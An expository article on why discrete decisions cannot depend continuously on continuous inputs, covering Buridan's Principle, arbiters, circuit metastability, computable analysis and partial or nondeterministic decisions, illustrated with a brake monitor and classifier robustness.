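# Discrete decisions from continuous inputs: must safety classifiers abstain or randomise?

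## What exactly is impossible, and how is it proved?

A discrete decision is a choice from a set of separate answers, such as "brake" or "go". Machines constantly make such decisions from quantities that vary continuously, such as a distance, a voltage or the brightness of a pixel. Topology, the branch of mathematics concerned with continuity, shows that if the possible inputs form one unbroken range and the answer depends continuously on the input, then the answer is the same for every input. A machine that gives different answers to different inputs must therefore lack some property that its designers would probably want.

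The underlying puzzle is known as Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. An ass standing midway between two bales of hay has no reason to choose either one, and starves. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, stated the problem mathematically. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at position x, and its position t seconds later is assumed to be a continuous function of x. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. So for any t, however large, there is a range of starting points from which the ass is still between the bales. Sherman (2017), in an MIT thesis, stated the corresponding limit for safety-critical software that computes with continuous values. Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018), in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces*, worked out what a programming language can offer in place of the impossible decision.

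### A monitor that must brake or go

Suppose a monitor in a vehicle reads the distance x, in metres, to the nearest obstacle ahead and must output "brake" or "go". It must output "brake" at 5 metres and "go" at 100 metres, since a vehicle that always brakes never reaches its destination. For simplicity, let x be any real number. Negative distances have no physical meaning, but excluding them would not change the argument. Let f(x) be the output at reading x.

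The monitor is total if it gives an answer for every reading, which rules out a monitor that sometimes hangs. It is deterministic if it always gives the same answer for the same reading, which rules out one that tosses a coin. A monitor with both properties is an ordinary function from readings to answers.

Continuity is defined using open sets. A set of readings is open if every reading in it has some room on both sides, meaning that for each x in the set there is a number ε above zero such that every reading within ε of x is also in the set. The readings strictly between 10 and 20 form an open set. If 20 is added, the set is no longer open, because some readings arbitrarily close to 20 lie outside it. Sherman and colleagues describe open sets as the observable properties of a point. In the monitor's case, a measurement accurate to a millimetre can confirm that a true distance of 19.99 metres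 is less than 20, but no measurement with any error can confirm that a true distance of exactly 20 metres is at most 20.

A map is continuous if, for every observable (open) property of the output, the inputs that give it form an open set. When the answers are discrete, every property is observable, since nothing lies between one answer and the next. For the monitor, continuity therefore means that the readings that give "brake" form an open set, and so do the readings that give "go". Equivalently, every reading has a margin around it within which the answer stays the same, though the margin may be tiny and may differ from one reading to the next.

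A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty, non-overlapping open parts. The real line is connected, as shown below, but a set made of two intervals with a gap between them is not.

### The theorem

*Every continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set is constant.*

Let B be the set of readings for which the monitor answers "brake", and G the set for which it answers "go". Both sets are open because f is continuous. No reading belongs to both because f is deterministic, and every reading belongs to one or the other because f is total. If neither set were empty, they would split the space of readings into two disjoint, non-empty open sets, which is impossible for a connected space. So one of them is empty, and the monitor gives the same answer for every reading.

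The argument is nearly the same with more than two answers. Let A be the set of inputs that give one of the answers that occur. A is open and non-empty. The inputs that give any other answer form a union of open sets, which is also open. Since the space is connected, this second set must be empty.

The proof uses each property of the monitor once: continuity makes the two sets open, determinism makes them disjoint, and totality makes them cover the space. Sherman and colleagues show that the continuous two-valued decisions on a space correspond one-to-one with the pairs of disjoint open sets that cover it. Dropping the covering condition allows partial decisions, and dropping disjointness allows nondeterministic ones. A later section discusses both.

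Connectedness is necessary for this impossibility as well as sufficient. Maguire (2023), in *Point-Set Topology*, a set of lecture notes from Dartmouth College, proves that any space that is not connected has a continuous decision that is not constant. Such a space splits into two open parts, and the decision that gives 0 on one and 1 on the other is continuous because both parts are open.

The theorem applies regardless of the number of discrete answers, so adding a third output, "unsure", for readings near 20 metres does not avoid it. "Unsure" is itself a discrete answer, and the theorem covers the set "brake", "unsure", "go" just as it covered the original pair. The monitor now has two places where its answer changes instead of one. Lamport considered the same proposal for a driver who stops at a railway crossing whenever he cannot tell if it is safe to cross, but that driver still has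 to decide whether he can tell.

### Why the real line is connected

The theorem applies to the monitor only if its readings form a connected space. The proof that the real line is connected, or in one piece, depends on the fact that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound.

Suppose two non-empty open sets U and V cover the line and do not overlap. Choose a in U and b in V, naming the sets so that a < b. Let E be the set of members of U from a to b. E contains a and is bounded above by b, so it has a least upper bound c, with a ≤ c ≤ b. Since U and V cover the line, c belongs to one of them.

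Suppose c is in U. Then c is not b, so c is less than b. Because U is open, it contains every number within some ε of c, including some that are larger than c and less than b. Those numbers belong to E, which contradicts the fact that c is an upper bound of E.

Suppose instead that c is in V. Then c is not a, so c is greater than a. Because V is open, it contains every number within some ε of c, so E has no member between c − ε and c, and it has none above c either. Then c − ε is an upper bound of E smaller than c, which contradicts c being the least upper bound. This case is therefore impossible too, so no such pair U and V exists.

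Maguire proves the result this way, and the University at Buffalo's course notes *Connectedness* give the mirror-image argument, starting from the greatest lower bound of V. Both versions work on any interval, so the result holds for a sensor with a range of 0 to 200 metres as well as for one with an infinite range. For the monitor, c is the reading at which the output changes from "brake" to "go". The monitor must output one of the two at c, and readings arbitrarily close to c give the other.

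The argument depends on the least upper bound. On the rational numbers (the fractions), both the argument and its conclusion fail. Maguire splits the rationals into the positive ones whose square exceeds 2 and all the rest. Both parts are open within the rationals because the split occurs at the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. A monitor that received only fractions could therefore switch its answer at that missing point and still be continuous at every reading it received. This exception matters very little, for a reason explained below.

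Real monitors usually have several inputs. Suppose this one reads both distance and speed, and outputs "brake" at one pair of readings p and "go" at another pair q. If f is continuous, then along the straight segment from p to q it gives a continuous decision on an interval with different values at the two ends, which the theorem has just excluded. The same argument works in any number of dimensions. A camera image with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, and the segment between two images is a gradual fade from one to the other. A continuous decision that gave the two images different answers would have to change somewhere during the fade without jumping, which is impossible for a discrete output.

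### What happens when one hypothesis fails

Three examples show that the theorem needs all its assumptions. Each lacks a different assumption, and in each the monitor gives different outputs at 5 and 100 metres.

In the first case, the inputs are not connected. Suppose the vehicle works in a yard where an obstacle is always either within 10 metres or more than 30 metres away. The monitor outputs "brake" on the near interval and "go" on the far one. Even at exactly 10 metres, every possible reading within a metre gives the same answer, so the decision is total, deterministic and continuous, but not constant. Digital computers work on this principle. Lamport points out that the voltage for each bit in a memory register lies in one of two separate ranges, one for 0 and one for 1, and that the computer never examines the register while a bit is changing. The gap disappears when an outside device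 sets a signal out of step with the computer's clock, because the computer may then read the voltage while it is between the two ranges.

The machine learning counterpart is a theorem in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If the examples of two classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly and keeps each label fixed within radius r of the example. The classifier outputs the sign of a score that changes gradually from one class to the other. Its label still jumps where the score is zero, but that surface lies in the gap between the classes, at least r from every example. The classifier's design cannot create this gap, which depends on the inputs the system will meet. If even one input falls in the middle of the gap, a small change to it can switch its label.

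The second example has a continuous output. The monitor sets a braking force instead of choosing between two commands: full force at 15 metres or less, none at 25 metres or more, and a proportion (25 − x)/10 of full force at a reading of x metres in between. This rule is total, deterministic and continuous on the whole line. Every intermediate force must occur at some reading, by the intermediate value theorem, which is a consequence of connectedness. For brakes that is harmless, even pleasant. Lamport recommends the same solution to people who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, since they can have half of each. In his railway crossing example, an intermediate outcome is dangerous. The car's position when the train arrives is a continuous function of the time at which the driver reached the stop sign. Early drivers have crossed by then and late ones are still waiting behind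 the line, so for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track.

In the third, the decision is not continuous. Let the monitor output "brake" when x is at most 20 and "go" when x is greater than 20. This threshold function is total and deterministic, its inputs are the whole connected line, and its outputs are discrete. The theorem does not apply because the function jumps at 20. The "go" readings form an open set, but the "brake" readings do not, since they include 20 but none of the numbers just above it. If 20 is assigned to "go" instead, the "brake" set is open but the "go" set is not.

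Trained classifiers also contain such jumps. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier on five one-dimensional examples, with class 0 at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 and class 1 at 0.7 and 1.0. A standard software library returned the rule "class 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 is at least zero". The rule classifies all five examples correctly, but its output jumps from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946, only 0.0054 below the training example at 0.7.

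The threshold function also shows what "impossible" means here. A decision on the real line can be total, deterministic and non-constant, as the threshold function is, but it cannot also be continuous. The theorem therefore limits real devices only if their answers must depend continuously on their inputs, which requires a further argument. One such argument appeals to how physical systems evolve. Another, for programs that receive their input as ever better approximations, is that every computable function is continuous, as *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* (Neumann, 2025) states. The next section examines both arguments.

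### A fixed safety margin

Engineers usually ask for robustness rather than continuity, meaning that a small sensor error should not change the answer. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) defines a classification as robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point. A decision that is robust at every point is continuous, so the theorem already covers it. The definition is weak in one respect, because the neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small. The threshold monitor satisfies it at every reading except 20.

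The result also depends on which sets count as open. Pichler and Tagliaferri note that if every set of inputs counts as open, every classification becomes robust at every point. Each reading on the line is then isolated from the others, and the theorem no longer applies. This choice is mathematically legitimate, but it amounts to assuming a sensor with no error. The usual open sets on the line fit a sensor whose error is small but never zero.

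A specification would normally fix the margin in advance. The setting is now a metric space, which is a set with a distance defined between any two points. A decision is r-robust at a point if it gives the same answer on every input within distance r of that point. The robustness version of the theorem is as follows.

*If a decision on a connected metric space is r-robust at every point, for one fixed r above zero, then it is constant.*

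The proof uses the first theorem. For any input x, every input within distance r of x gives the same answer as x. The set of inputs with a given answer therefore contains a ball of radius r around each of its points, so it is open. This holds for each answer, so the decision is continuous, and a continuous decision on a connected space is constant.

On the line, a reader can work through a second proof by hand. Suppose the margin r is half a metre. We start at 5 metres, where the answer is "brake", and move up half a metre at a time. Each reading is within the margin of the one before it, so the answer stays the same. After 190 steps the reading is 100 metres and the answer is still "brake".

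This walk never uses a least upper bound, so it applies more widely than the theorem about continuity. It works on the rational numbers, because fractions lie close enough together to step along. The monitor that switched its answer at the missing square root of 2 was continuous, but it has no fixed margin, because for any r, some fraction just below the switch is within r of another just above it. The walk also works on a digital sensor that reports whole centimetres. Izza and Marques-Silva observe that for discretised features, the negative result still holds if the margin is at least as large as the discretisation step. A smaller margin imposes no requirement, since no other reading lies within it. Rounding to whole centimetres therefore does not help a designer who wants protection against errors of half a metre. A gap in the possible inputs does help if it is wider than the margin, because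 the walk cannot cross it. In the yard where distances between 10 and 30 metres never occur, any margin below 20 metres is attainable.

Izza and Marques-Silva prove two results of this kind for classifiers on real-valued features. First, for any margin, no classifier that gives more than one answer is robust everywhere. Second, every such classifier has a point where it is not robust, however small the margin. The second result is stronger because the same point fails for all margins. In the proof, they join two differently classified inputs by a line segment and take a point on it where the class changes. They assert that this point exists, which follows from the least-upper-bound argument above.

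They then conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, which is more than the theorem supports. The theorem shows that some inputs must fail, but not which ones or how often a system will meet them. For the threshold monitor with a margin of half a metre, the readings that fail lie in a band one metre wide around 20, so a certificate issued for the reading 60 is correct. In their five-point example, the classifier is robust at 0.7 for any margin below 0.0054. Their objection does hold against anyone who checks a sample of inputs, finds each one robust, and reports that the classifier is robust everywhere.

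### What a designer can give up

A monitor that outputs "brake" at 5 metres and "go" at 100 has to do without at least one of the properties in the proof. The main candidates, in terms of the monitor, are these:

- An answer everywhere. A partial decision gives no answer on some inputs. The monitor might settle quickly at 5 and at 100 metres and compute forever at exactly 20. This differs from outputting "unsure", which is an answer.
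- A time limit. Lamport's version of the principle concerns decisions with a deadline. Without one, the monitor can take longer and longer as the reading approaches the point of indifference, though if it is deterministic and continuous there must still be a reading at which it never finishes.
- A single answer per input. Often more than one answer is acceptable, say anywhere from 15 to 25 metres, and the set of such inputs is the overlap region. A nondeterministic decision may give either acceptable answer to the same reading, with no probabilities implied. A randomised decision draws its answer from a stated probability distribution that depends on the reading, and the probability of "brake" can then fall smoothly from one to zero.
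- Independence from the past. Under hysteresis the monitor keeps its previous answer until the reading has moved clearly past the point at which it adopted that answer. At 20 metres it may output "brake" on one occasion and "go" on another, depending on where the reading came from.
- Agreement between nearby inputs. The threshold function makes this choice: it accepts a jump, and with it a band of readings where a small sensor error changes the answer.
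- The discrete output or the connected inputs. A designer can sometimes replace the two commands with a graded braking force, or arrange matters so that intermediate readings never arise.

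## Why should a real decision depend continuously on its input?

The rule "brake if x is at most 20" is total, deterministic and not constant, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it jumps at 20. The rule takes one line of code to write. If a machine could apply it exactly and on time to a real distance, the theorem would be irrelevant to brakes. There are three arguments that no machine can do this, based on computation, measurement and physics. They rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions differ in strength.

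### A program sees only finitely many approximations

A real number generally has infinitely many digits, so no program can read them all. In computable analysis, the study of computation with real numbers, a program requests approximations instead. *Continuous and monotone machines* (Konečný, Steinberg and Thies, 2020) defines a name of a real number x as a function that takes any accuracy ε above zero and returns a fraction within ε of x. If x is a length, the program may request it to within a metre, then a centimetre, then a micrometre. There is no fixed limit on the number of requests, but the program must stop after finitely many to give an answer.

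Suppose a monitor works this way and halts on every input. Suppose also that it receives a distance x under a name that answers each request for accuracy ε with a fraction within ε/2 of x, and that after some requests it outputs "brake". Let δ be the finest accuracy it requested, and let y be any distance within δ/2 of x. Each fraction returned for a request of accuracy ε is within ε/2 + δ/2 of y, which is at most ε because δ ≤ ε, so the same fractions are valid approximations of y. Given a name of y that contains them, the monitor would follow the same steps and output "brake". Every distance within δ/2 of x therefore gets the same answer as x, which is what continuity at x means for a discrete decision.

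At a distance of exactly 20 metres, the name may return the fraction 20 every time. However many requests the program has made, the true distance could still be slightly more than 20, for which the rule requires "go". A program that never gives a wrong answer can therefore never finish at 20. *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation* (2024) describes a language in which comparing two real numbers behaves this way, returning the right answer when they differ and running forever when they are equal.

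The proof assumes that the answer does not depend on which approximations arrive. It uses this assumption twice, first to choose a convenient name for x and then to pass from one name of y to y itself. Without it, the proof fails. For example, a monitor might request the distance once, to within a metre, and output "brake" if the fraction it receives is at most 20. This monitor always halts, and it answers correctly at 5 and at 100 metres. But at a true distance of 20.3 metres, 19.8 and 20.9 are both valid approximations, and the monitor brakes on 19.8 but not on 20.9. Dowek (2023), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers*, calls this kind of computability non-extensional and sets it aside as irrelevant to describing the laws of nature. Sherman and colleagues treat such a program as making a nondeterministic decision about the distance.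 Most working software behaves like this monitor, since it acts on whatever reading it has.

The result also depends on how the program receives the number. If the decimal digits arrive one at a time, a program can output "go" from 20 metres upwards and "brake" below by reading the whole-number part, provided that nobody writes 20 as 19.999…. But something has to produce those digits, and Turing discussed the difficulty of doing so in 1937, in a correction to his 1936 paper on computable numbers. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, give the example of a procedure whose successive approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. No finite number of these approximations is enough to determine the first binary digit, because a later one may fall just above or just below 1/2.

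Decimal input also makes some simple arithmetic impossible. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives the example of multiplying 0.333… by 3. The program cannot start its output with 1, because a later input digit smaller than 3 would bring the product below 1. It cannot start with 0 either, because a later input digit larger than 3 would take the product above 1. Computable analysis uses approximations with a stated accuracy partly because they avoid this problem.

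Émile Borel stated in 1912 that computable real functions are continuous. Nobody had yet defined an algorithm, so his definition of a computable function was informal, as Brattka (2016) notes in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*. Grzegorczyk in Poland and Lacombe in France developed the theory in the 1950s. Christoph Kreitz and Klaus Weihrauch later identified the ways of naming points, called admissible representations, for which continuity on names matches continuity on the points. Sherman and colleagues credit the impossibility of total, deterministic decisions on connected spaces to Weihrauch, in *A Simple Introduction to Computable Analysis*. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* calls the continuity of computable real functions folklore and derives it from two results in Weihrauch's later textbook: computable functions on infinite strings are continuous, and the standard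 representation of the real numbers is admissible.

A decision must still be continuous even if the program can inspect the rule that generates the approximations. Such a program takes an algorithm for x and returns an algorithm for the result. Avigad and Brattka report that Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, and independently Ceitin, proved that functions computed this way are continuous at every computable number. The decision must therefore still be constant. If it gave "brake" at 5 and "go" at 100, a program could keep halving the interval, each time keeping a half with "brake" at one end and "go" at the other. This would compute a number with both answers arbitrarily close to it, so the decision would not be continuous there.

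Other models of computation avoid the result through stronger assumptions. In the model of Blum, Cucker, Shub and Smale, a machine holds real numbers exactly and can test whether two of them are equal, so the threshold rule is computable. That model suits the study of algorithms, but whether such exact comparison is possible is the question here. An ordinary processor can also compare two stored numbers, because they have finitely many digits. A program can therefore apply a threshold to a digitised reading without contradicting the computational argument, which concerns the whole path from the distance to the answer, including the step that produces the reading.

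### A reading with error cannot separate nearby inputs

Most sensors supply a reading with some error and do not refine it on request. Suppose the distance sensor can return any value within 10 centimetres of the true distance. True distances of 19.95 and 20.10 metres can then both produce the reading 20.02. More generally, if the error is at most e, any two distances no more than 2e apart share a possible reading, because the value halfway between them is within e of both. A monitor that receives only the reading must treat the two distances alike whenever that reading occurs.

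For the answer to depend only on the true distance, any two distances within 20 centimetres of each other must get the same answer. This is robustness with a fixed margin of 2e. If we take the previous section's walk from 5 to 100 metres in steps of 20 centimetres, the answer therefore never changes.

The argument assumes that the error varies between readings of the same distance. A sensor that always reads 10 centimetres short only moves the threshold by 10 centimetres. A sensor that always rounds the same distance to the same number is also harmless here, because the monitor's answer is still a function of the true distance, with a jump in it.

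It also assumes that the monitor must always give the same answer at the same true distance, which engineers seldom require. If both answers are acceptable between 15 and 25 metres, the monitor can apply the threshold to its reading and ignore the error. It may then brake at a true distance of 20.05 metres on one occasion and not on another. So measurement error alone does not prevent a machine from deciding promptly. But this argument assumes that the monitor already has a definite reading. If the reading is digital, producing it from a continuous quantity is itself a discrete decision.

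Dowek connects the computational argument to physics by arguing that if computable real functions are enough to describe the laws of nature, then no physical process can tell apart two sufficiently close magnitudes in a finite time. The premise is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, an unproven hypothesis that, roughly, a computer can compute whatever a physical process can.

### Buridan's Principle

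Lamport argues from physics that no device can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. He calls this Buridan's Principle. He wrote the paper in 1984 for a general scientific audience, but *Science* rejected it, and *Foundations of Physics* published it in 2012.

We assumed earlier that the ass's state at any later time is a continuous function of its state at the start. The principle extends this assumption to every physical system. For systems that obey well-behaved differential equations, the assumption is a mathematical theorem.

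Lamport's main example is the ungated railway crossing from the previous section. Some arrival times at the stop sign leave the car on the track when the train comes, and because the track has width, these times fill an interval.

The argument does not depend on how the driver decides, so better judgement cannot remove the interval. Lamport suggests that in practice a driver in this position would start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch several times between the brake and the accelerator. A gate can make the accident less likely, but some arrival times still lead to it. If the driver hesitates while the gate is coming down, the gate may hit the car's roof and slow the car enough to leave it in the train's path.

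It is unknown whether such accidents happen. Lamport calls this an open question in his paper and points out that investigators who have never heard of the phenomenon are unlikely to identify it as a cause. In a later note, he says he suspects that it does cause serious accidents. He also describes a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal options. Its theoretical formula gave a time that grows without limit as the options become equal. The formula fitted the data, but the author then drew a bounded curve through the same data and never mentioned the difference. This suggests psychologists had overlooked the effect, but it is not evidence about whether the effect causes accidents.

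### The limit is on the deadline

The principle allows a device to decide, but not by a guaranteed deadline. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) describes a simple device that shows this. An arbiter reports which of two events happened first, in this case which of two buttons someone pressed first. The device's internal state z starts at 0. While only the first button is down, z rises at 1 per second, and while only the second is down, it falls at the same rate. Once both are down, z changes at the rate Lz, where L is a positive constant. The device reports "first" when z reaches 1 and "second" when it reaches −1.

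If someone presses the first button ε seconds before the second, z equals ε when both are down. It then grows as ε·exp(Lt) and reaches 1 after ln(1/ε)/L seconds. With L equal to 1 per second, the device takes about 7 seconds to decide if the lead is a thousandth of a second, and about 14 if it is a millionth. The device decides correctly for every lead other than zero, but no deadline is long enough for all of them. If the presses are exactly simultaneous, z stays at 0 forever.

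Branicky proves that no arbiter can do fundamentally better if it is deterministic, behaves the same way whenever someone uses it, and has finite gain. Finite gain means that when two of its possible states are a distance d apart, their rates of change differ by at most Ld, for some constant L. The gap between two runs can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(Lt) in t seconds. Suppose that such a device always answered by some deadline T. The possible time differences between the presses form a connected range, so by the fixed-margin theorem there are arbitrarily close timings that give different answers. Two runs with close enough timings would still be nearly identical at time T. But the states for "first" and "second" must be a definite distance apart, so the two runs could not have given different answers by then, contradicting the supposition.

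Branicky criticises earlier authors for citing the topological theorem without first showing that the device's output depends continuously on the timing. Some mathematical models that combine continuous quantities with instantaneous switching allow a perfect arbiter. The physical argument therefore depends on the assumption that real components have finite gain.

Lamport recalls another objection from engineers in a note on *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, a paper he wrote with Palais in 1976 (Lamport and Palais, 2017). They thought that continuity did not apply to a flip-flop, the circuit that stores a single bit, because it has only two stable states. The paper accepts that the final state is a discontinuous function of the initial one, but shows that the device's behaviour over time is still continuous if two behaviours count as close when they stay close for a long time. In Branicky's device,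 z follows almost the same path for leads of ε and −ε for as long as one likes, if ε is small enough. The two paths reach opposite answers only after that time.

An arbiter can fail even when it has unlimited time to decide. In *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct*, Mendler and Stroup consider an arbiter that controls two processors' access to a shared resource. They require it to grant one of two competing requests eventually, and never to withdraw a grant while the request continues. They prove that any continuous device that meets these and a few similar conditions will grant both requests in some pairs. Branicky's device avoids this failure by never answering when the presses coincide. Branicky doubts that results about unlimited time matter much in practice, since noise affects every real device.

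### Metastability in computer circuits

Computer designers encountered Buridan's Principle when handling signals from devices such as keyboards, because these signals aren't synchronised with the computer's clock. Suppose 0 volts means 0 and 5 volts means 1. If the computer checks for a signal while the voltage is changing, it may find 2.5 volts. Some circuits may then treat the signal as a 0 and others as a 1. An early report on the problem, *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem*, mentions a significant reduction in the reliability of several commercial machines.

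A circuit that has not yet settled on 0 or 1 is metastable. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a golf ball resting on top of a bump between two hollows, where the slightest disturbance sends it down one side or the other. The core of a flip-flop is a loop of two inverters, each pushing the other towards the opposite voltage. If the input changes just as the clock closes the loop, the two voltages may start almost equal. Their difference V then grows as V₀·exp(t/τ), where V₀ is the starting difference and τ is a time constant of the circuit. This is the same exponential growth as in Branicky's arbiter, with 1/τ in place of L.

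A synchroniser is a circuit that gives a flip-flop time to settle before anything else uses its output. Its reliability depends on two rates. Let T_w be the width of the window around each clock pulse in which a change of input can cause metastability, f_c the clock frequency, and f_d the rate at which the input changes. If the changes come at random times, the flip-flop becomes metastable T_w·f_c·f_d times per second on average. The probability that it is still metastable after a settling time S is exp(−S/τ). The mean time between failures is therefore

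MTBF = exp(S/τ) / (T_w · f_c · f_d).

As an illustration, Ginosar takes τ = 10 picoseconds, T_w = 20 picoseconds, a clock of 1 gigahertz and an input that changes 100 million times per second. The denominator is then 2 million per second, so the flip-flop becomes metastable about twice every microsecond. The formula gives the following intervals between failures:

| Settling time S | S/τ | Mean time between failures |
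|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ns | 20 | about 4 minutes |
| 0.3 ns | 30 | about 62 days |
| 0.4 ns | 40 | about 3,700 years |
| 1 ns (one clock cycle) | 100 | about 4 × 10²⁹ years |

Each additional tenth of a nanosecond of waiting multiplies the interval between failures by about 22,000. Kinniment (2009) gives a rule of thumb that waiting about 35τ gives a single synchroniser a century between failures. A product with a thousand synchronisers would fail a thousand times as often.

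The exponential also means that failures become much more frequent if a circuit is slower than its designer expected. Ginosar considers a chip running at low voltage and high temperature, with τ at 100 picoseconds and T_w at 200, and an input that changes only a thousand times per second. With one clock cycle of 1 nanosecond to settle, the formula gives a failure about every two minutes. With two cycles, the average time between failures rises to about a month, and with three, to more than a thousand years.

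The usual remedy is to pass the signal through two flip-flops in a row, so the first has about one clock cycle to settle before the second reads it. The output is then a clean 0 or 1 except in very rare failures, but it may unpredictably change either one or two cycles later, so designers have to allow for both. Ginosar tells of a spacecraft whose designers fed the same signal into two synchronisers side by side. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, which turned on too many units at once, and the power supply blew up during a ground test.

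Lamport notes briefly, using video input as his example, that analogue-to-digital conversion has the same problem. The monitor's sensor produces a voltage, and a converter turns it into a number by comparing it with reference levels. Each comparison is a discrete decision about a continuous quantity, and the converter has to finish it before the computer reads the result. A comparator amplifies the difference between two voltages until the output is clearly high or low, so a very small difference takes longer. Rounding to whole centimetres replaces the single boundary at 20 metres with thousands, one between each number and the next, so the principle still applies.

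This physical limit hardly matters for a brake monitor. If the monitor can spare a tenth of a second, a comparator with a time constant of 10 picoseconds has ten billion time constants in which to settle. Once the number is in memory, software can apply the threshold in a fixed number of steps. The decision still jumps at the threshold, so a small sensor error can change it when the distance is close to 20 metres.

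### Noise and quantum measurement

Lamport argues that noise prevents anyone from starving the ass deliberately but cannot prevent it from starving by accident. A common objection is that a ball can balance on a knife edge in theory, but tiny vibrations always make it fall in practice. If the ball starts at a random position, however, vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. In classical physics, randomness also only reflects ignorance of particles' exact positions and velocities, and that ignorance does not make their motion discontinuous. Lamport and Palais add that noise can make it impossible to predict which inputs will cause a long delay.

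Circuit engineering supports this reply. Thermal noise in a flip-flop is far larger than the tiniest starting voltages, so it pushes the circuit off an exact balance. But Ginosar warns against relying on noise to get a latch out of metastability, because noise also changes the latch's starting voltage, moving some runs away from the balance point and others towards it. The proportion of runs that take a long time stays about the same, and the failure formula still holds.

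Quantum mechanics is a harder case, because some quantum measurements can only give discrete results. An electron's spin, measured along any direction, is always either up or down. Lamport describes an arbiter based on this. A magnet controlled by the incoming signal sets the spin of an electron, and a second magnet then deflects the electron up or down, towards one of two detectors. If the signal is changing while the spin is being set, the spin is unpredictable, but the measured result must still be either up or down. The device therefore seems to decide within a fixed time whatever the input.

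According to Lamport, the device fails because of the uncertainty principle. To finish on time, it must release the electron from a limited region of space. Confining the electron's position this way leaves its momentum with no upper limit, so there is some probability that the electron will move too fast for the second magnet to deflect it properly and will pass between the detectors. A real apparatus of this kind produces a continuous spread of paths with two peaks, and deciding which peak a path belongs to is again a discrete decision about a continuous quantity.

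Lamport generalises this into a law of measurement. If a measurement that takes a bounded time can give results near x and results near z, it must also have some probability of giving a result near any y in between. One could use a measurement that broke this law to build a device that decides within a bounded time whether a quantity is above or below y.

This part of the case is an argument from plausibility. Lamport says he has no general argument that the principle survives discrete quantum results, and that his analysis of one device shows only why he finds this plausible. He also knows of no general continuity theorem for systems that obey partial differential equations, such as those for waves and fluids. For these systems, he relies on the fact that physicists have usually required any meaningful theory to be continuous. In the 2012 version he added that a careful analysis in *Operational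 Quantum Physics* (1995), by Busch, Grabowski and Lahti, confirms his conclusion about the electron device. He also added that newer theories of quantum measurement may allow the principle to be derived.

No experiment can confirm the principle exactly, since an arbiter that has not decided within a week might still be guaranteed to decide within a year. Lamport compares this to Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which measurements can support only approximately. Engineers can, however, observe that some decisions take far longer than usual. An arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond can hang for several milliseconds when a test circuit searches for its balance point.

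## How do partial and nondeterministic decisions get round the theorem?

A decision can depend continuously on an input from a connected space and still give two different answers, provided it gives no answer for some inputs or allows more than one answer for the same input. Sherman and colleagues worked out both options for programs that compute with exact real numbers. Both keep the decision continuous, so a program that gives an answer needs only a finite approximation of its input to do so.

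### Decisions as pairs of open sets

A yes/no decision has two sets of inputs: P, where it may answer "yes", and Q, where it may answer "no". Continuity requires both sets to be open.

A partial decision may leave some inputs in neither set, and a nondeterministic one may put some inputs in both. A decision can do either, both or neither, which gives four kinds, shown here for the monitor that reads a distance in metres:

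| | The two sets do not overlap | The two sets overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Every reading is in at least one set** | Total and deterministic: "brake" at every reading, "go" at none | Nondeterministic: "brake" below 25, "go" above 15 |
| **Some readings are in neither set** | Partial: "brake" below 20, "go" above 20 | Partial and nondeterministic: "brake" between 0 and 25, "go" between 15 and 200 |

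On the real line, the top left cell contains only constant decisions. The other three contain useful ones.

A partial decision on the line may leave only a single point, such as 20 metres, without an answer, whereas a nondeterministic decision needs its two answers to overlap on a whole interval. If P and Q are both non-empty and cover the line, they must share some input, because the line is connected. The set they share is open, so it contains an interval. A designer who wants an answer at every reading must therefore find a range of readings where either answer is acceptable. Sherman built his 2017 thesis partly around such pairs of properties, at least one of which always holds, and called them binary covers.

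The two requirements come from the definition of a continuous map. Sherman and colleagues describe a map by listing, for each observable property of the output, the open set of inputs that produce it. For an ordinary continuous map, this list must preserve unions, the whole space and intersections. The rule for the whole space means that every input produces some output. The rule for intersections means that no input can have both "brake" and "go" as possible answers, because it would then need a possible answer that is both, and none exists. Partial maps drop the rule for the whole space, nondeterministic maps drop the rule for intersections, and both keep the rule for unions.

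### Two ways to compare a number with zero

The partial comparison returns "positive" if x is above 0 and "negative" if x is below 0. A program for it can request x to within 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and stop once the possible values of x all lie on one side of zero. If x is 0.004, the program might receive 0.01, 0.006 and 0.0043. After the first two approximations, x could still be on either side of zero. The third places x between 0.0033 and 0.0053, so the program returns "positive". If x is exactly 0, the program requests approximations forever.

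*Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (Konečný, Park and Thies, 2022) represents the result of such a comparison as an endless stream of digits. The digits are 0s while the comparison is undecided, after which a 2 means "true" and a 1 means "false". If the comparison never finishes, the stream contains only 0s. Even after a million 0s, an observer cannot know whether the next digit will be the answer. A controller therefore cannot respond to a missing answer as it could to an explicit "abstain" output, which a later section discusses.

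The tolerant comparison, which has a tolerance ε > 0, always returns an answer. It may return "positive" whenever x is above −ε, and "not positive" whenever x is below ε. These two sets of inputs cover the line and overlap between −ε and ε.

Let ε be 0.01. The program requests one approximation that differs from x by less than 0.01. If the approximation is above zero, the program answers "positive"; otherwise it answers "not positive". An approximation above zero means that x is above −0.01, so "positive" is allowed. An approximation of zero or less means that x is below 0.01, so "not positive" is allowed.

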